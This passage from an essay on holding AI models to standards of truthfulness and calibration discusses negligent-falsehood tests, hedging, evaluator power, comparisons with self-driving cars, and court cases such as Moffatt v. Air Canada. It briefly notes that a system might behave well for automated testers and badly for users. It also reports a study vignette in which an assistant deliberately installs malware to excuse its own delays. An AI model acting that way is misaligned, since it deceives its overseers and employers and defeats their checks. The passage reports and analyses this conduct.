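Their example is a model that sells hats and tells customers that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. Evaluators would first estimate how accurate the claim is, using all the evidence, including anything discovered later. They would then ask whether a group of benchmark AI systems could have spotted the problem with the information available at the time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pass mark is 30%, the evaluators score the claim at 5% and the benchmark systems score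 it at 15%. The claim is negligent because both scores are below the pass mark. If the only evidence against it had been a laboratory report that came out a week later, the benchmark systems might have scored it at 80%, and the claim would have been false but not negligent.

The test does not depend on why the model made the statement, which avoids arguments about what the model believes or intends. It also does not depend on how capable the model is, because otherwise a company could escape blame by selling a weak one.

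This standard differs from all three standards for calibration. It compares the model with what other AI systems can currently do, rather than with people or perfection, so it rises as they improve. It has the same weakness as judging professionals by their profession's own customs, because if every sales model exaggerates, none looks negligent next to the others. Evans and colleagues suggest that in such cases the evaluators could build their own system for comparison, though they admit this could be expensive.

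### From false statements to misplaced confidence

The idea of a negligent falsehood already covers some overconfidence. Evans and colleagues say that a claim that is probably true could still be unacceptable if its wording suggested far more confidence than it deserved. If a model calls a mushroom "definitely" edible when the evidence makes that only 60% likely, an evaluator can fault the sentence even if the mushroom turns out to be harmless.

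Smaller exaggerations would be hard to detect from a single complaint. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it sounds 80% sure, and a user complains about one such answer, which was false. The model gets 30% of these answers wrong, but a perfectly calibrated speaker would still get 20% wrong, so one false answer is only weak evidence that the model exaggerates. But if a tester grades 1,000 such answers, the measured accuracy will nearly always be between 67% and 73%, clearly below 80%.

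Evans and colleagues distinguish adjudication, in which evaluators judge a disputed statement after a system has made it, from certification, in which they test a whole system before release. They treat calibration as a property of the system and would test it alongside the system's rate of negligent falsehoods. A calibration rule would therefore have to rely mainly on certification and tests of released models, and allow complaints about single answers only in the worst cases.

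The reasons given for holding AI to a stricter rule on lying apply unevenly to overconfidence. The argument that AI escapes the law is weaker for overconfidence, because people mostly escape the law there too. No court fines a neighbour for saying "I'm certain" too often. Her reputation restrains her instead, and reputation restrains a chatbot much less.

The argument from ability depends on calibration. Evans and colleagues think AI could avoid serious falsehoods because it doesn't have to answer every question. It only has to distinguish the questions it can answer reliably from those it can't, and decline the latter or mention its uncertainty. A calibration test measures whether a model can make that distinction. Damani and colleagues' small model was much better calibrated on familiar kinds of question than on unfamiliar ones.

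The argument from design barely applies to calibration. A developer can make a model refuse to discuss medicines, but nobody knows how to build one that is guaranteed to express exactly the right amount of confidence on new questions.

The ease of checking models is an even better reason for a calibration rule, because testers can grade far more statements from a model than from a person. But Evans and colleagues warn that test questions may not resemble what users ask, and that a system might behave well for an automated tester and badly for people. They suggest also examining some of a system's first few hundred real conversations, if the users agree.

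A rule about confidence also conflicts less with free speech, because it doesn't stop a model from making any particular claim. Evans and colleagues would let a model say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that nearly every scientist disagrees.

### Hedging everything

A stricter rule can still do harm if it is badly designed. Under the negligent-falsehood test, a developer is always safer when its model sounds less confident, so a cautious company might have its model hedge everything.

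Suppose a model gives 900 answers that are 98% likely to be right and 100 that are 60% likely to be right. On average, 18 of the 900 and 40 of the 100 are wrong. Users take a statement without a hedge to mean 98% and "I think" to mean 60%. The table compares using "I think" for none of the answers, for the 100 doubtful ones and for all of them. The last column assumes a user has time to check 100 answers and starts with the hedged ones.

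| Answers the model hedges | Unhedged false statements | Average confidence compared with accuracy | Mistakes the user catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 3.8 points too high | about 6 |
| The 100 doubtful ones | 18 | equal | 40 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | 34.2 points too low | about 6 |

A regulator that counted only confident false statements would give the best mark to a model that hedged everything, even though its hedges would be useless. A regulator that measured calibration would detect the problem, because a model that sounds 60% sure and is right 94.2% of the time is badly underconfident. The fear of excessive hedging is therefore a good objection to penalising only overconfidence, but a much weaker one to a strict standard of calibration, which counts errors in both directions.

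Evans and colleagues think users would limit excessive hedging by choosing models that used fewer caveats. They compare endless caveats to terms of service, which nearly everyone ignores. But the same preference for confident answers can also push hedging below the right level. Students in Price and Stone's study preferred an overconfident financial adviser to a well-calibrated one, so a developer whose model expresses uncertainty may lose customers to a rival with a more confident model.

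This puts a developer that acts alone at a disadvantage, which is a reason to apply the same rule to all developers. If every competitor has to comply, nobody gains customers by exaggerating. Evans and colleagues also doubt that the market would supply enough truthfulness on its own, because users can't detect every falsehood and much of the benefit of trustworthy AI goes to people other than the buyer. They compare the problem to corruption, which persists in many countries even though customers would presumably prefer honest companies.

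A common rule works only if it is hard to avoid. If users can easily switch to a more flattering model that nobody tests, the rule mainly hurts the developers that obey it. Evans and colleagues therefore say that the expected penalty for ignoring a standard should exceed the cost of following it.

### Who decides what is true

Someone has to mark the models' answers, which gives them power over what models say. Evans and colleagues take this danger seriously, citing the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government could appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings would become precedents or training data for later judges. Even honest judges could hold on to a mistaken consensus for too long.

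They suggest several protections. Evaluators should rely on evidence rather than precedent and keep revisiting their decisions. Models should remain free to say almost anything with a suitable caveat. There could be several evaluating bodies, or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia or a prediction market, although more bodies give interest groups more chances to capture one.

Testers can measure a model's calibration on a sample of questions with undisputed answers, such as what a train ticket cost last year or which team won a match. They therefore need less power to decide what is true than if they had to rule on every claim the model makes. But a model that is well calibrated on train fares may still be far too sure about economics.

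On disputed subjects, Evans and colleagues propose that evaluators could fault any overconfident claim, whichever side it takes. A model that flatly says a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment would fail, while one that reports the evidence and the disagreement would pass. This is sensible when a question really is open, but someone has to decide which questions are open. In the 1950s, a body friendly to tobacco companies could have ruled that the sentence "smoking causes cancer" was too confident, without having to ban it. Allowing any claim with a caveat doesn't prevent this, because the compulsory caveat is what misleads people.

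This risk is a reason to keep enforcement away from current political disputes and to publish the test questions and answers, but it does not justify tolerating a model that is 20 points overconfident about doses or train times.

### The self-driving comparison

Critics of strict safety rules most often object that the rules cause delay, and the best-known version of this objection concerns cars. In *The Enemy of Good*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared two policies for self-driving cars. One allowed the cars on the roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other kept them off until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across a wide range of assumptions, early release nearly always saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

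If human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year and self-driving cars would kill 90, ten more people die each year the region waits for better cars. A critic of stricter rules for machines can argue similarly that if a chatbot is slightly better calibrated than the people its users would otherwise ask, holding it back until it is nearly perfect leaves those users with worse advice.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), however, found in *How safe is safe enough?* that people were reluctant to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars were extremely safe. They attributed this partly to a general aversion to algorithms and partly to most people's belief that they drive better than average. The demand makes sense for someone who really does. If a driver whose crash rate is 70% of the average switched to a car whose rate is 90% of the average, their risk would rise by 29%. But many of the people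 who believe they drive better than average must be wrong, so their demands are poor evidence of how safe the cars need to be.

The comparison with chatbots fails in one important respect. A car that isn't safe enough has to be kept off the road, but a developer can release an overconfident model with more modest wording. If answers that sound 90% sure are right 75% of the time, the developer can make them sound 75% sure, and users lose none of the model's knowledge. A rule about overconfidence alone therefore shouldn't cause long delays, though a rule that demanded much better resolution still could, because improving resolution takes more work than changing the tone.

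Calibration is also easier to test than the safety of self-driving cars. Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet must drive enormous distances before anyone can measure its death rate, and much of that driving has to be on public roads. A developer can estimate a language model's calibration before release, using several thousand questions.

Another difference favours leniency for chatbots. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk, whereas a chatbot's false answer mostly affects the person who asked for it, although chatbots also make things up about other people and companies. But an overconfident answer hides the risk of error, so the user can't consent to it.

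### People already judge AI differently

People seem to have a double standard for machines, whether or not it is justified. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether one assistant's misconduct changes what people think of other assistants. Participants read about a workplace assistant, described as either a chatbot or a person, that deliberately downloaded malicious software so it could blame the damage for its own delays. In a control version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and did its job.

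In the first experiment, with 720 participants, the misconduct lowered opinions of the assistant and of its group (chatbot assistants or human personal assistants). The effect on opinions of the group didn't differ significantly between chatbots and humans. In the second, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name, and the groups were AIs in general and humans in general. This time the misconduct lowered opinions of the group only when the assistant was an AI. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people may see AIs as more alike because they see them as outsiders.

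The results are mixed on whether people judge AI more harshly. Participants in the first experiment judged the individual chatbot more severely than the human assistant, but those in the second judged the individual AI less severely. Earlier research on blame is also mixed. In some studies people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents, while in another they were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible. Some of the conduct judged, such as sabotaging an employer's computers, is also very different from sounding too sure about a museum's opening hours.

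People's habit of judging one AI system by another's mistakes is only partly defensible. If one copy of a model is overconfident about tax law, every other copy is too, and models from different companies also share many errors. But someone who distrusts a well-calibrated medical model because a shopping chatbot once misled them is reasoning poorly, and a regulator shouldn't make the same mistake.

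If one company's overconfident chatbot lowers trust in every company's models, careful developers are harmed too, and their users may start ignoring good advice. Manoli and colleagues warn of this loss of trust. This risk is a reason for regulators to set a minimum standard for every developer, even if the public's reaction is completely unreasonable.

### A floor and a target

The floor and the target for a model's calibration can differ, because missing them has different consequences. Much of the quarrel over double standards rests on the assumption that there has to be one standard. A developer whose model falls below the floor should have to fix it, limit its use or withdraw it. If the model is above the floor but short of the target, the developer has broken no rule, but should keep working on it and publish the results.

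Suppose people are overconfident by 10 points on questions in some subject, and a regulator sets the floor for models at that level and the target at zero. A model that is overconfident by 15 points on the same questions fails. One that is overconfident by 7 points may stay on sale while its developer improves it, and one that is overconfident by 2 points hardly needs more work. This satisfies defenders of human parity, because no model is taken off sale for being only as overconfident as people, and it gives their opponents a target that doesn't treat human error as good enough.

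The penalties begin at the same level of error that we accept from people, which answers most of the charge of unfairness. But we don't penalise people in ordinary conversation for being overconfident by more than 10 points, so even a rule that only requires models to match people puts a burden on developers that ordinary speakers don't face. The justification has to come from the differences between models and people, above all from how easily a developer can test and correct its model.

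Evans and colleagues favour minimum standards that start lenient and rise as the technology improves, so that the cost of compliance doesn't keep useful systems from being offered. They also accept that some uses may be so dangerous that a minimum should apply whatever AI can currently do, even if that keeps models out of those uses for some years. Under this approach, a model that recommends drug doses would have a different minimum from one that recommends television programmes.

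If the minimum standard for calibration never changes, developers may stop improving once they meet it. A standard tied to other models' performance avoids this, but it could fall if the whole industry got worse. A regulator could require the stricter of two standards, human performance on the same questions or the level most models achieved the year before.

### What courts ask of operators

So far, courts have mostly judged operators by existing law, and some companies have asked for more lenient treatment than a person would get. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly said that passengers could apply for them after buying a ticket. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia tribunal rejected this and found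 the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

A Munich court went further in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. When someone searched for a publishing house together with the German word for a scam, the overview answered "yes" and associated the publisher with disreputable companies it had no connection to. On 28 May 2026, the court treated the overview as Google's own statement and granted an injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the court's theory of liability unusual, though heNDs the falsehood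 ordinary. German law protects search engines that merely list other people's pages, and Google wanted the same protection for the overview. The judges refused because the overview made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, and Google could have checked the overview against those pages.

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that the overview was complete in itself and nothing in it suggested it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court also said the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every answer. The ruling isn't final, and Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

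A vague hedge didn't protect Google, because the injunction also covers a version of the overview that mentioned only "indications" of scams. By the time of the judgment, the overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the disreputable firm, which helped the publisher far more than a "possibly" would have.

The judges also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression, because an algorithm produced the overview and it did not express anyone's conviction. This is close to Evans and colleagues' view that AI has a weaker claim to free speech than people do.

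American courts have been more cautious. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about its limits meant a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the output as fact. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to pursue a claim that Google's Bard chatbot had defamed him. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. She hasn't decided whether Google is liable.

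If a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" protects a company, the company can meet its legal duty without telling users which answers to doubt. The notice has no resolution, because the same words accompany the date of a battle and an invented crime. If courts instead ask, as the Munich judges did, whether the answer itself gave users a reason to check, developers have an incentive to hedge specifically where the model is uncertain.

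None of these cases required a company to show that its model was calibrated. Each began with a particular false statement that harmed someone, and most overconfidence never leads to such a case. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) call the wider problem "careless speech", meaning confident, plausible answers that contain errors or misleading references, or leave out context, and do gradual harm. They found that existing European duties to tell the truth cover only particular professions, sectors and platforms, and they propose a new duty for developers to reduce careless speech. The EU's AI Act did little to help the publisher in Munich, because the court read it as giving at most a right to complain to a regulator. A user who believes 15 slightly exaggerated answers a month will rarely have a loss worth suing over,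 so a legal duty of calibration would need an authority that can test thousands of answers without waiting for a complaint.
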